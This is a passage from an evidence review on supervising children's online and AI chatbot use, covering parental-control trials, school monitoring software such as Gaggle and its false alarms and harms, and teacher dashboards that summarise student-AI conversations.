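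The findings about technical performance probably don't apply to AI. Many older filters blocked addresses or keywords, whereas a chatbot's safeguards shape its answers. The findings about arguments and trust are more likely to apply, because a fifteen-year-old may resent being watched whatever the software is.

### Giving parents information or software

Only one of the 40 studies measured children's internet use before and after parents had the chance to use controls. In that study, *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2018) ran an experiment with 7,707 parents in Chile. The parents had children in seventh and eighth grade who had good marks, came from poor households, and had received a free computer and a year's internet access from the government.

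The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups and sent each parent a weekly text message for 14 weeks. Every message expressed the hope that the child was making good use of the laptop. One group received only this message. A second group also learned how much data their child had downloaded in a recent week, and whether this was more or less than a typical child downloaded. A third group got an offer of help by phone with the parental controls in Windows 8, and a fourth got both the information and the offer.

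The internet provider logged the children's use, so the results didn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Messages with information about downloads reduced use by 6–10%, and the reduction lasted after the messages stopped. The children were online for about three hours a day at the start, so if time fell in proportion to data, they spent about 11 to 19 fewer minutes online each day. Offering help with the software had no significant effect.

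That second result doesn't prove that the software was useless, because only 15% of the parents offered help installed it that way. If it had cut use by 20% in those homes, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 3%, which is hard to detect. But Gallego and colleagues also looked at the days just after installation and found no change, so a large effect is unlikely. They suspect that low-income parents face considerable obstacles in using such software.

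The information reduced use most among children who were online a lot but whose parents hadn't thought it was too much. This is encouraging for oversight of AI, since many parents don't know whether their child uses a chatbot. A message saying that their daughter had spent nine hours that week with an AI companion, three times as long as most girls her age, might have a similar effect.

Messages also reduced use more when they arrived on unpredictable days than when they always came on the same day, and this difference was about as large as the effect of the information. Even the message with no information reduced use for the first few weeks. Parents may stop noticing a summary that arrives every Sunday evening, even if it is useful.

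After receiving the information, some of the Chilean parents had calm discussions with their children, and others became more likely to punish them. Either response might be adequate for a child who downloads too many videos, but punishment could be dangerous for a child who has told a chatbot about wanting to die.

Data use would also be a poor measure of chatbot use, because typing for an evening uses far less data than watching video. A child who confided in an AI every night could still look like a light user.

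### Training parents

Training takes up parents' time, whereas software makers can build a control once and offer it to millions of families. The best evidence that training is worth the time comes from *The Effectiveness of a Novel Parental Training Program* (2025), a randomised trial of Parental Vigilant Care. In this approach, parents learn to talk to their child without judging, watch for warning signs, and become stricter only if those signs appear. For example, a parent might start by asking about a new app and set firm limits only if the child begins to sleep less because of it.

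The trial compared 92 families who attended three training sessions with 65 who got no training. The children were 12 to 16 years old, and 77% were boys. Trained parents reported fewer conflicts, felt less helpless and knew more about what their child did online. Their children reported less problematic and less unsafe internet use.

The phone records are better evidence than the parents' reports, because parents knew which group they were in, and those who spent three evenings in training may want to believe that it helped. Software logged the children's phone activity for a week before the training, during the three weeks of training and for eight weeks afterward. Their time online and use of unsafe sites gradually fell. However, the logs covered only phones, so they would have shown the same pattern if children had switched to laptops.

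Tel Aviv University's public registry entry for the trial, *Examining the Efficacy of "Technological Parental Monitoring" Approach Versus "Parental Vigilant Care"*, lists 297 families in four groups: training, filtering software on the child's phone, both, or neither. The 2025 article compares only the group that received training alone with the group that received neither. Without results for the two software groups, it is impossible to tell whether training works better than monitoring, the comparison named in the registered title, or whether trained parents do better with software than without it.

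The registry entry also reports the final sample size and describes the methods in the past tense, so its current version was written after the trial. Readers therefore can't use it to establish which comparisons the researchers had planned from the start.

Families could join only if the parents thought online activity had already harmed the child's schoolwork, sleep, mood or relationships. The trial excluded children with a psychiatric diagnosis. Its results therefore apply best to families where problems have begun, and less well to those with no problems or very serious ones.

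Of the programmes researchers have tested, this one should transfer most easily to AI, because parents can ask about Character.AI in the same way as they ask about Instagram. Its main weakness is that parents increase their supervision only after they notice a warning sign, and a teenager's conversation with a chatbot may produce very few that they can see.

#### Screen time across several trials

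*Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of programmes that taught parents about digital safety, and pooled eight of them to estimate the effect on children's screen time. The effect is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and negative values mean less screen time. Some of the studies were randomised, and the others were quasi-experimental, meaning that families were not assigned to groups at random.

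| | Randomised trials | Quasi-experimental studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 5 | 3 |
| Participants | 1,091 | 151 |
| Hedges' g | −0.47 | 1.90 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.85 to −0.08 | −4.36 to 8.16 |

The programmes appear to have reduced screen time in the randomised trials. The average effect was −0.47 standard deviations, or about 42 minutes a day if the standard deviation of children's daily screen time was 90 minutes. But results in individual trials ranged from −0.05, almost no effect, to −1.22, a very large one. About 88% of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one programme would achieve.

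The quasi-experimental result is unusable. Its confidence interval includes zero and huge effects in both directions, and implies a p-value of roughly 0.55, so chance could easily explain the result. Zgambo nevertheless calls the effect large and reports a p-value below 0.001. The estimate also points towards more screen time. The article gives the variation between the three quasi-experimental studies as 0% in its abstract and 99.71% in its results. The p-value reported for the randomised trials looks wrong too, since their interval implies about 0.02, but that is still reasonable evidence of an effect.

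The programmes succeeded most clearly in reducing screen time. Parents generally knew more afterwards, but most measures of behaviour didn't change significantly, including cyberbullying and parents' rules about television and games. The children ranged from toddlers to teenagers, and no study followed them for more than four months.

Screen time is often the wrong thing to measure for AI, because a teenager can have a dangerous conversation in ten minutes or spend two hours getting good help with chemistry. If a trial measured only screen time, a programme that halved both would look successful, even though the teenager lost an hour of useful help.

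#### Short videos for parents

*Empowering Parents to Support Children's Online Security and Privacy* (Chen, Distler and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that covered chatbots only briefly. The researchers made six videos for parents, lasting 29 minutes in total. The last, about five minutes long, covered generative AI, deepfakes and sexual blackmail. Over 14 weeks, American parents of children in grades 6 to 9 received either a video every two weeks or none. The parents rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after.

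| Average score | No videos: before | No videos: after | Videos: before | Videos: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the child's online risks | 4.16 | 4.14 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Confidence in protecting the child | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.50 | 3.59 |
| Frequency of supervision | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Talking through how to make decisions | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.90 | 4.06 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the videos increased parents' awareness, confidence and two kinds of conversation, but not supervision overall. The gain in awareness is hard to see in the averages, because parents who watched the videos scored 0.15 points higher than the other parents before the trial and 0.16 points higher after it.

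The conclusion about awareness rests on a statistical model in which the videos helped parents less the higher they had scored at the start. The model's main figure, a gain of 1.38 points, is for a parent who started at 0, which is impossible because the scale begins at 1. The estimated gain is about 0.45 points for a parent who started at 3 and roughly 0.08 points for one who started at 4.2, which is about average. These two estimates leave out a separate adjustment for parents who had tried the advice. The videos may well have helped the least aware parents, but most parents in the trial already rated themselves highly.

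Dropout makes even these gains uncertain. The researchers assigned 185 parents to the videos and 135 to the comparison group, but the final analysis included only 88 of the first group and 113 of the second. Parents in the video group had to watch the first five videos to stay in the study. Those who did were probably keener than those who gave up, so the two groups were no longer as similar as random assignment had made them.

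The trial also collected no information from the children. Parents can feel more confident about protecting a child without protecting the child any better, and the extra confidence might even do harm if they have never opened the chatbot the child uses.

*Short-Term Effects on Parenting and Adolescent Well-Being* is a randomised trial of general parenting advice. In it, 321 families filled in 100 daily diaries, and another 225 did the same but also received a feedback report and six weeks of tips. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups. Teenagers felt better supported by their parents as the study went on, possibly because keeping a diary makes parents more attentive, but the trial can't confirm this because every family kept one.

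### Meta's Project MYST

Project MYST, an unpublished survey that Meta conducted with the University of Chicago, has had far more publicity than any of these trials. In February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer in a Los Angeles court case over social media addiction read out findings from it. The survey covered 1,000 teenagers and their parents, according to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*.

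The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026) quotes, from the court transcript, the findings of a study that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had approved. The study found no association between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use, whether the parents or the teenagers reported the supervision. Mosseri testified that he didn't remember the study.

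The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, took this to mean that supervision makes no measurable difference, and Geo News reported that controls have little effect on compulsive use. Neither conclusion follows, because worried parents supervise more, and this could hide a benefit of supervision.

Suppose that supervision cuts a teenager's social media use by two hours a day, and that parents supervise only when they see a problem. Heavy users, who would otherwise spend five hours a day on social media, are supervised and spend three. Light users spend three hours a day without supervision. A survey would then show no association between supervision and social media use, even though supervision had reduced use in every family that tried it.

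The study also measured only attentiveness, which is narrower than what the headlines suggested. Attentiveness is how deliberately teenagers use social media, not how long they use it or whether it harms them. "Supervision" can mean anything from a conversation to an app that locks the phone, so a result for supervision as a whole could hide a useful kind among useless ones.

MYST is still weak evidence against a large benefit. With a simple random sample of 1,000 families, a measured correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so the survey was big enough to detect a strong association. If supervision does have a large effect, then either something such as parents' worry cancelled out the association, or the questions measured supervision badly. Outsiders can't check either explanation because Meta hasn't published the study.

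Other surveys suggest the opposite. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *How Parenting and Self-Control Mediate the Link Between Social Media Use*, children are far less likely to spend four or more hours a day on social media if they have good self-control, or if their parents restrict screen time, supervise them and have a strong relationship with them. This is no better as proof that supervision works, because an easygoing child may get on well with her parents, accept their limits and have little interest in TikTok anyway.

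Neither survey was about chatbots. To learn whether supervising AI use helps, researchers would need to give randomly chosen parents a tool or information and compare their children with those of the other parents in the study, as Gallego and colleagues did.

### Resentment, evasion and spying

Children often hate parental control apps. In 2018 Arup Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted on Google Play, and found that 76% gave the app one star. The reviewers complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents.

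People who review an app tend to have strong feelings about it, and a child whose phone locks at ten every night may give the app one star because the lock works. The children didn't object to every form of control, though, and were more positive about apps that gave them some say or helped them get on with their parents.

In studies that Livingstone and Stoilova reviewed, both parents and children worried that controls eroded trust and caused arguments. However, a Spanish survey found that controls did not make children feel less supported at home, and the parents who learned Parental Vigilant Care reported less conflict than untrained parents. The damage may therefore depend on how parents supervise and whether the child knows about it.

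Monitoring a child's AI chats probably puts trust at greater risk than monitoring the websites they visit. A browsing history might show that a girl looked up depression, but a chat log could contain everything she would have written in a diary. If she learns that her father reads it, she may stop confiding in the chatbot. That could be good for her if she talks to a friend instead, but bad if she talks to nobody.

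She could also open another account. Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, told the US Senate that documents from the Los Angeles trial showed Meta knew about "finstas", second Instagram accounts that teenagers hide from their parents, and set up a team to increase their use. Lanier was one of the winning plaintiff's lawyers, so this is one side's account of the documents. The incentive is plausible, though, because a company that earns money from attention gains as much from a second account as from a first.

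Hidden accounts are a particular problem for alerts, because a parent linked to one of a teenager's ChatGPT accounts will get no alerts about conversations on another.

Families may accept these drawbacks for controls that don't work. The California State Assembly cites a test in which 64% of Meta's safety tools were ineffective and only 17% worked as described. Test accounts registered to teenagers still received sexualised posts and posts about self-harm. Faulty tools also make research on supervision harder to interpret, because when a study finds no benefit, the cause may be a broken filter rather than a parent's failure.

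Some parental control apps create risks of their own. In a 2025 audit, Eva-Maria Maier, Leonie Tanczer and Lukas Daniel Klausner compared 20 parental control apps from Google's official store with 20 that parents have to download from elsewhere. Of the 20 from outside the store, eight showed possible signs of stalkerware, which is software for secretly spying on someone, often a partner. Half of the 20 had no privacy policy, and three sent sensitive data unencrypted, so a stranger might be able to intercept it.

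The apps in the official store did better in the audit, and its findings aren't evidence against the controls built into ChatGPT or Instagram, which a teenager can see. But those controls don't let parents read conversations with the AI, so a frightened parent who is determined to read them might turn to the kind of app the audit warned about.

### Younger children and children at higher risk

The case for close supervision is strongest for younger children. *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use* (Geurts, 2025) followed 315 Dutch children and teenagers, average age 13, through four surveys about six months apart. At the start, none had more than one of nine symptoms of problematic social media use, such as being unable to think about anything else. Geurts then looked at who developed more symptoms, and whether their parents had set rules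 about when, where and for how long they could be online.

Strict rules made no significant difference across the whole group. But children younger than about 12.3 years were less likely to develop problems if they had stricter rules, while teenagers older than about 15.7 years were more likely to.

Geurts had predicted that rules would protect younger children more than older ones, which makes the pattern more credible than one found by searching through the data. The effect sizes are very uncertain. For the younger children, the results are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a two-thirds reduction in the odds for each one-unit increase in strictness.

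The study was also observational. Starting with children who had few symptoms makes it less likely that existing problems led parents to set the rules, but a parent may notice trouble in a sixteen-year-old before it appears in a questionnaire. The surveys ran from 2020 to early 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted family life, and most of the parents had been to college or university.

A similar pattern seems likely with AI. A nine-year-old is more likely than a sixteen-year-old to accept a rule that chatbots are used only in the living room, and less able to get round it. Sitting beside a young child also intrudes little on the child's privacy. The rule is more insulting to a sixteen-year-old, who will soon have to manage without it.

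One small study of children aged 2 to 6 found that technical limits worked better when the family had set them together. But Geurts found that involving adolescents in setting the rules made no difference to whether the rules prevented problems. Involving them may still be worthwhile to avoid arguments.

Children at higher risk have more to gain from supervision at any age, and alerts about them are more likely to be correct. In Project MYST, teenagers who had been through more hardship, such as bullying or being close to someone with a drinking problem, were less attentive to their social media use. They may need more help from adults than other teenagers do.

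Livingstone and Stoilova describe an American study of adolescent girls who had been maltreated. Girls whose parents supervised them with safety in mind saw less sexual content, received fewer sexual advances and met fewer online contacts in person. Control software alone was not associated with these differences. The finding is correlational, like most of the evidence on controls, but it is consistent with the Parental Vigilant Care trial, in which parents who stayed involved helped children who were already having difficulties.

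However, some of these children are at risk because of their parents. If a tool can alert only one linked parent, there may be no suitable person for it to contact about a girl whose father drinks. Letting her name an aunt or a school counsellor might provide one.

When a sixteen-year-old is at high risk, age is a reason for looser supervision and risk is a reason for closer supervision. Parents could account for both by dropping the time limits, leaving on alerts about self-harm and telling the teenager exactly what would trigger one. Geurts studied rules about when, where and how long teenagers could be online, and did not test such alerts.

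## Studies of monitoring in schools

OpenAI and Meta don't let parents read a child's conversations with their chatbots, but if the child uses a school laptop, a reviewer at a software company and someone at the school may both read them. Most American secondary schools use student activity monitoring, software that scans what students write or view on school accounts and devices and alerts staff to possible danger. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes documents that this software flagged in Vancouver, Washington, including poems, college essays and excerpts from role play with AI chatbots.

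### From a pupil's screen to the school

Many parents don't know about this monitoring. In summer 2025 surveys reported in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hand in hand*, 89% of teachers and 87% of high-school pupils said their school monitored what pupils did online. Only 50% of parents said so, while 25% said it didn't and 25% weren't sure. Among teachers at schools that monitor, 29% said the software also covered pupils' personal devices.

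O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies selling online monitoring software to American schools and studied their websites. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock, and ten used AI to flag what pupils did. Only six mentioned people who review the flags. What the companies do may differ from what their websites advertise. If the other eight have no reviewers, school staff have to sort the real dangers from the false alarms themselves.

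Gaggle, one of the largest companies, does use reviewers. About 1,500 school districts use its software to monitor some 6 million pupils. Bryan and Lurye describe the process:

1. An algorithm scans what pupils write or search for on a school device at any hour, or on a personal device when they log in to a school account.
2. If it detects possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers.
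3. If the reviewers think the problem might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. It phones school officials if the danger seems imminent.
4. In rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

This resembles how OpenAI alerts parents, except that school staff see what the pupil wrote and can judge it for themselves.

Letting staff see the text also creates a security risk. When reporters asked the Vancouver district what kinds of content Gaggle flagged, officials accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive documents that named pupils. Anyone with the links could open them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login, but only after 72 hours. The company says emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to open them quickly. That is a reasonable concern, but anyone who is forwarded a link during those three days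 can still read a pupil's private writing.

Some schools use a chatbot that pupils know is meant for their wellbeing. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes one that asks the pupil to confirm a possible danger. If the pupil says yes, the chatbot asks how serious it is, suggests a hotline, helps the pupil write a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. Asking the pupil is an easy way to catch false alarms, but a suicidal pupil who denies the danger might wait a day for help.

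### Nights and weekends

Pupils take school laptops home, and 39% of teachers at schools that monitor told the Center for Democracy and Technology that monitoring continues outside school hours. If an alert arrives late at night, the counsellor who would read it may be asleep.

Some schools send these alerts to the police instead. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 37% of teachers at schools with out-of-hours monitoring said the police received those alerts directly. Researchers from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others about monitoring for suicide risk. They reported in Time that many schools automatically sent suicide alerts to the police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff were available to read them.

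The police can reach a suicidal pupil quickly, which may save a life. But an officer has probably never met the pupil, so the school loses the main advantage of supervision by someone nearby. The parents may also not be involved. LAist describes a mother who did not learn that software had flagged something on her son's device until after the school had contacted the police.

Spill's *With teens comfortable confiding in AI, should schools embrace it* describes a better response. A staff member named Phillips, whose school uses Alongside, got an alert about a pupil and spent the evening on the phone with his mother, trying to find out how much danger he was in. She also called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point of greeting her in the hall. This response depended on Phillips giving up her evening, and one success doesn't show how often it would work, but she could do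 things that a police officer with a screenshot could not.

### How many alerts are false

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from school districts' records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts from a ten-month period in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework.

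This suggests a positive predictive value of a little over a third, after Gaggle's reviewers had already removed some false alarms. The value for emergencies alone is probably much lower, because the remaining alerts may include problems such as bullying or drug use. Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 60 such threats, all in those ten months, they would make up about 5% of the alerts.

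The two articles give figures for four districts that used Gaggle:

| District | Period | Alerts | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two thirds were non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | About 2,200 pupils flagged | About 10% of all pupils in the district |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 1 school year | Nearly 1,000 | 281 about suicide, 168 about harassment |
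| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

Polk County received about one alert a year for every 1,000 of its more than 100,000 pupils. In Vancouver, roughly 100 in every 1,000 pupils were the subject of alerts. Pupils in Vancouver are surely not a hundred times more likely to be in danger. The Polk figure counts alerts that reached the district's safety programme, which may have been only the most serious, and districts can also adjust the software's settings. The number of alerts is therefore a poor guide to how many pupils need help.

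Alerts may be few enough for one person to read each properly. One Vancouver counsellor received three or four a month, far fewer than the 11 a week in the earlier illustration of a lenient detector without reviewers. In about half the cases, the district contacted the parents immediately, and the counsellor said families often hadn't known about the problem.

False alarms still affect pupils. In Lawrence, the school called pupils from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had wrongly detected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the photos, so the pupils needed backup copies to show that they contained no nudity. Another Lawrence pupil set off an alert while editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". According to the Knight Institute, public records show that monitoring software has flagged pages containing the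 Book of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*.

Some staff don't mind these mistakes. A counsellor in Vancouver said alerts gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. Bryn Foster, a pupil there whose principal called her in over a mildly violent short story, was glad the school was being careful but found it "a bit much". A friendly chat does a pupil little harm, but the harm is greater if the pupil decides to stop writing stories.

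### What schools do after an alert

An alert can accurately report what a student wrote and still lead to a harmful response. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

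Anyone who read the whole chat could have seen that the message was an offensive joke. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff who understood the joke would have had little freedom to act on that. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they might have had the knowledge to oversee the system well but lacked the power. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

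The 72 hospitalisations in Polk County are harder to judge. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who seems dangerous to themselves or others. Some of those pupils may be alive because of it. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember being held this way as traumatic. Nobody can say how many of the 72 it helped without knowing what happened to them afterwards.

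Schools also use alerts to punish pupils. Education Week (2022) reports that 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, while 54% said it had connected pupils with a counsellor, therapist or social worker. In *Hidden Harms*, 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contact with pupils. These are shares of teachers, so they don't measure how many pupils were helped or punished. A teacher who knew of one detention and twenty counselling referrals would have answered yes to both questions.

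Discipline is clearly not a rare misuse of monitoring software, and it can affect the pupils who most need support. A teacher told RAND researchers about a pupil with a mental health problem whom the school suspended instead of sending to a counsellor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Off Task* (2023) found that pupils with disabilities and LGBTQ+ pupils reported more discipline because of monitoring. The organisation found that by 2025 such consequences were still common but had levelled off or declined slightly.

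Monitoring can also out pupils, revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. In the 2022 survey, 13% of pupils said that this had happened to them or someone they knew. The Center for Democracy and Technology put the figure at 29% among LGBTQ+ pupils. These percentages don't measure the share of pupils whom monitoring has outed, because many pupils could know about the same case.

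The Vancouver documents provide a small but more direct count. At least six pupils had written about being gay, being transgender or struggling with their gender, and the alerts potentially revealed this to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff found Gaggle helpful in a pilot that began in 2021. But an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. In 2023, the board voted to stop using Gaggle.

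The Durham case shows why contacting parents automatically can be a mistake. The alert may have been right about self-harm, and most parents would want to know. But the counsellor has to decide what to tell them, and may need to ask the pupil first whether it is safe to tell them everything.

### How pupils react

About half of the pupils in the 2022 survey said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew the school was monitoring them. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, told Bryan and Lurye that she was "too scared to be curious" and stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

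Pupils who are in trouble may do the same. The Vancouver counsellor considered Gaggle good at catching signs of suicide and self-harm but said pupils find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. A teenager who moves a conversation about suicide from a school laptop to a phone may be in as much danger as before, but the school will no longer know.

O'Daffer and colleagues point out that pupils whose only computer comes from the school are monitored more heavily than those who have their own. Families may also have no practical way to opt out, because many districts lend laptops only if parents accept the monitoring. Zoe's father asked whether she could bring her own laptop instead, and the district refused.

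Monitoring can also help pupils. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with staff. The former superintendent said the pupil knew that a staff member was reading the messages and, in effect, was using them to ask for help. This worked because the pupil knew about the monitoring and trusted whoever was reading. In Durham, by contrast, a teacher who did not know that the school was testing Gaggle promised pupils confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. The software then alerted officials to something private that a pupil had written.

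Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, persuaded their school district to exempt their files from monitoring by Gaggle, and a group of current and former pupils sued the district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional searches. The district later replaced Gaggle with a rival product, ManagedMethods. According to Signegy's *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post, a federal judge ruled that the switch did not end the case.

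### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Monitoring companies claim to save many lives. A Gaggle spokeswoman told Education Week (2021) that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a year. It counted cases that schools had reported back to it, or in which a pupil's writing contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Finding a plan is very important, but it doesn't always prevent a death, because some of those pupils would have survived anyway and a friend or parent might have noticed others.

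Bryan and Lurye reported in 2025 that no independent research had shown that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. RAND's report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), also reports that little is known about how these programmes help or harm pupils. The RAND researchers added in Time that no study had followed up flagged pupils to check whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils whom the software missed. The share of at-risk pupils that the software detects is therefore unknown.

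*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) compared pupils who had set off a severe alert about suicide or self-harm with pupils who had not, 227 in all. Those with alerts had more risk factors in their online activity, such as cyberbullying. This finding may help companies build better detectors, but the study can't show whether the alerts helped anyone, because it did not compare monitored pupils with unmonitored ones.

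The study of Alongside comes closer to testing outcomes, but it compares pupils before and after they used the programme. Teenagers often seek help when they feel worst, so many would feel better a few months later with or without a chatbot. Its results would also reflect the whole programme, including the wellbeing support, so they couldn't isolate the effect of alerting staff.

A trial that counted deaths would need millions of pupils. If 10 in every 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year and monitoring reduces this to 8, researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million pupils in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 7 million pupils is more than the number Gaggle monitors.

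A smaller trial could still be useful if it measured something more common. Districts often introduce software a few schools at a time, so they could choose the order at random. Researchers could then compare how many pupils in each school got counselling, went to hospital after harming themselves or had contact with the police. They could also ask pupils in anonymous surveys whether they had thought about suicide and whether an adult had helped.

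Such a trial would probably find that results depend on how schools respond to alerts. In Owasso in 2024, Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager, died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district, which had Gaggle, had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, mainly homophobic bullying. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that don't have enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor. A trial could compare those two uses of the money.

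### A teacher's time

Teacher dashboards have a narrower purpose. A maths teacher whose pupils use an AI tutor wants to know who is stuck, who is copying answers and whether the tutor's explanations are right. The teacher could learn much of this by reading the conversations, but there are far too many to read.

Suppose 30 pupils each have 20 exchanges with the tutor during a lesson. If the teacher spends 10 seconds on each exchange, reading all 600 takes 100 minutes. Four such classes a day would take nearly seven hours.

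The teacher could save time in several ways. The times below are based on 20 seconds for each summary and a minute for each flagged exchange, which gives the teacher time to read what came before the exchange.

| What the teacher reads | Time | What the teacher can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 exchanges | 100 minutes | Little, except through tiredness |
| 30 summaries, one per pupil | 10 minutes | A brief remark that the summary leaves out |
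| 12 flagged exchanges | 12 minutes | Anything the software doesn't flag |
| 3 pupils' full conversations | 10 minutes | Everything the other 27 pupils wrote |

A summary is a good way for a teacher to learn that a pupil spent most of the lesson on common denominators. It could easily omit that the pupil typed "what's the point", since that was one line out of 20 exchanges and was unrelated to fractions. A flag might catch that line but would not alert the teacher to a pupil who worked politely through the lesson and understood none of it.

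Reading three full conversations is the only one of the three shortcuts that lets the teacher check the software. If the summary of a conversation leaves out something important, the teacher learns to trust the other summaries less. A teacher who chose different pupils each time would read everyone's work once every ten lessons. Reading the three conversations and the summaries would take 20 minutes a lesson, which is still a lot for a teacher with four classes.

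### What teachers wanted from an early dashboard

An early prototype shows why teachers may want to see more than a summary. For *Designing Prompt Analytics Dashboards to Analyze Student-ChatGPT Interactions in EFL Writing* (2024), Kim, Yoon and colleagues worked with six university teachers of English as a foreign language. Their students wrote essays all semester on a platform with ChatGPT built in. After two months, the researchers gave the teachers printed chat logs from three students, beside the essays, and asked them to think aloud as they read.

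The teachers often couldn't judge a request to ChatGPT from its wording. All of them worried about students who asked it for whole paragraphs, and one had seen students paste in paragraphs without reading them. But another noticed that weaker writers often got stuck at the start, and thought a generated passage could help them structure an essay. To tell these cases apart, a teacher has to see the request, ChatGPT's answer and how the student then changed the essay. A dashboard that flagged every request for a paragraph as cheating would also flag students who wanted help with structure.

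Using ChatGPT also gave the teachers more work. They had to read chat logs as well as essays, and they had to teach students how to use the tool. They found checking for plagiarism the most tedious task, and one thought it was almost impossible to check every suspicious case. One teacher wanted to filter the chats by the week's learning objectives.

The researchers then built a prototype dashboard that combined chat logs with the history of each essay, and asked the teachers about it after the semester ended. So the teachers had experience of AI in their courses, but had not taught with the dashboard.

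### A dashboard that hides the conversations

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, tried to save teachers' time and protect students' privacy by showing teachers only summaries of students' conversations with an AI tutor. A filter removes sensitive information from each conversation, and a second AI then writes a report on it.

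The report sorts the student's requests into three groups: planning the work, checking progress and fixing problems, and improving a solution. It also summarises what the student seemed to want and where they had difficulty, and lists possible risks such as relying too heavily on direct answers. The instructor can see each student's reports and an overview of the class, but not the conversation.

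The researchers tested the prototype in a three-hour workshop with six university instructors, all of whom had taught programming or related courses, and eight students. It contained 230 real conversations by 22 students in an introductory programming class. Participants explored it for about 30 minutes and then rated it from 1 to 5:

| Group | What they rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors | Easy to understand | 4.50 |
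| Instructors | Useful | 4.50 |
| Instructors | Saves time | 4.67 |
| Instructors | Trustworthy | 4.00 |
| Instructors | Acceptable for privacy | 4.17 |
| Students | Helpful for learning | 4.00 |
| Students | Comfortable with what it shares | 4.25 |
| Students | Willing to receive the summaries | 4.38 |

These ratings show that the idea appeals to people who have just seen it, but not that it works. Nobody taught a class with the dashboard, so the instructors were guessing how much time it would save, and the students never had to decide what to ask a tutor while their own instructor could see a summary.

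The rating for trust is the most worrying. All six instructors agreed that the summaries were trustworthy, although they couldn't compare them with the conversations. The researchers did not measure the summaries' accuracy, and they acknowledge that the AI's output may be incomplete or wrong. An instructor with only a summary has no way to notice a mistake in it, whereas the Greek teachers who corrected an AI's harsh marks too little could at least see the pupil's work.

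Some instructors asked for more evidence. One wanted the option of reading the details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much to share. Opening a conversation only when there is a reason would be a sensible compromise, but the second AI would then choose which ones to open. If it wrongly judged a student to be fine, nobody would read that student's conversations. Random spot checks would address this but would reduce privacy somewhat.

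Instructors also wanted to see frequent mistakes across the class and changes in each student's use over time. Tracking changes over time could be useful beyond programming, since the experts in Yu and colleagues' study looked for patterns in companion chats. Software that summarises every conversation could show a pattern that takes six weeks to develop, which a teacher can't see by reading one conversation.

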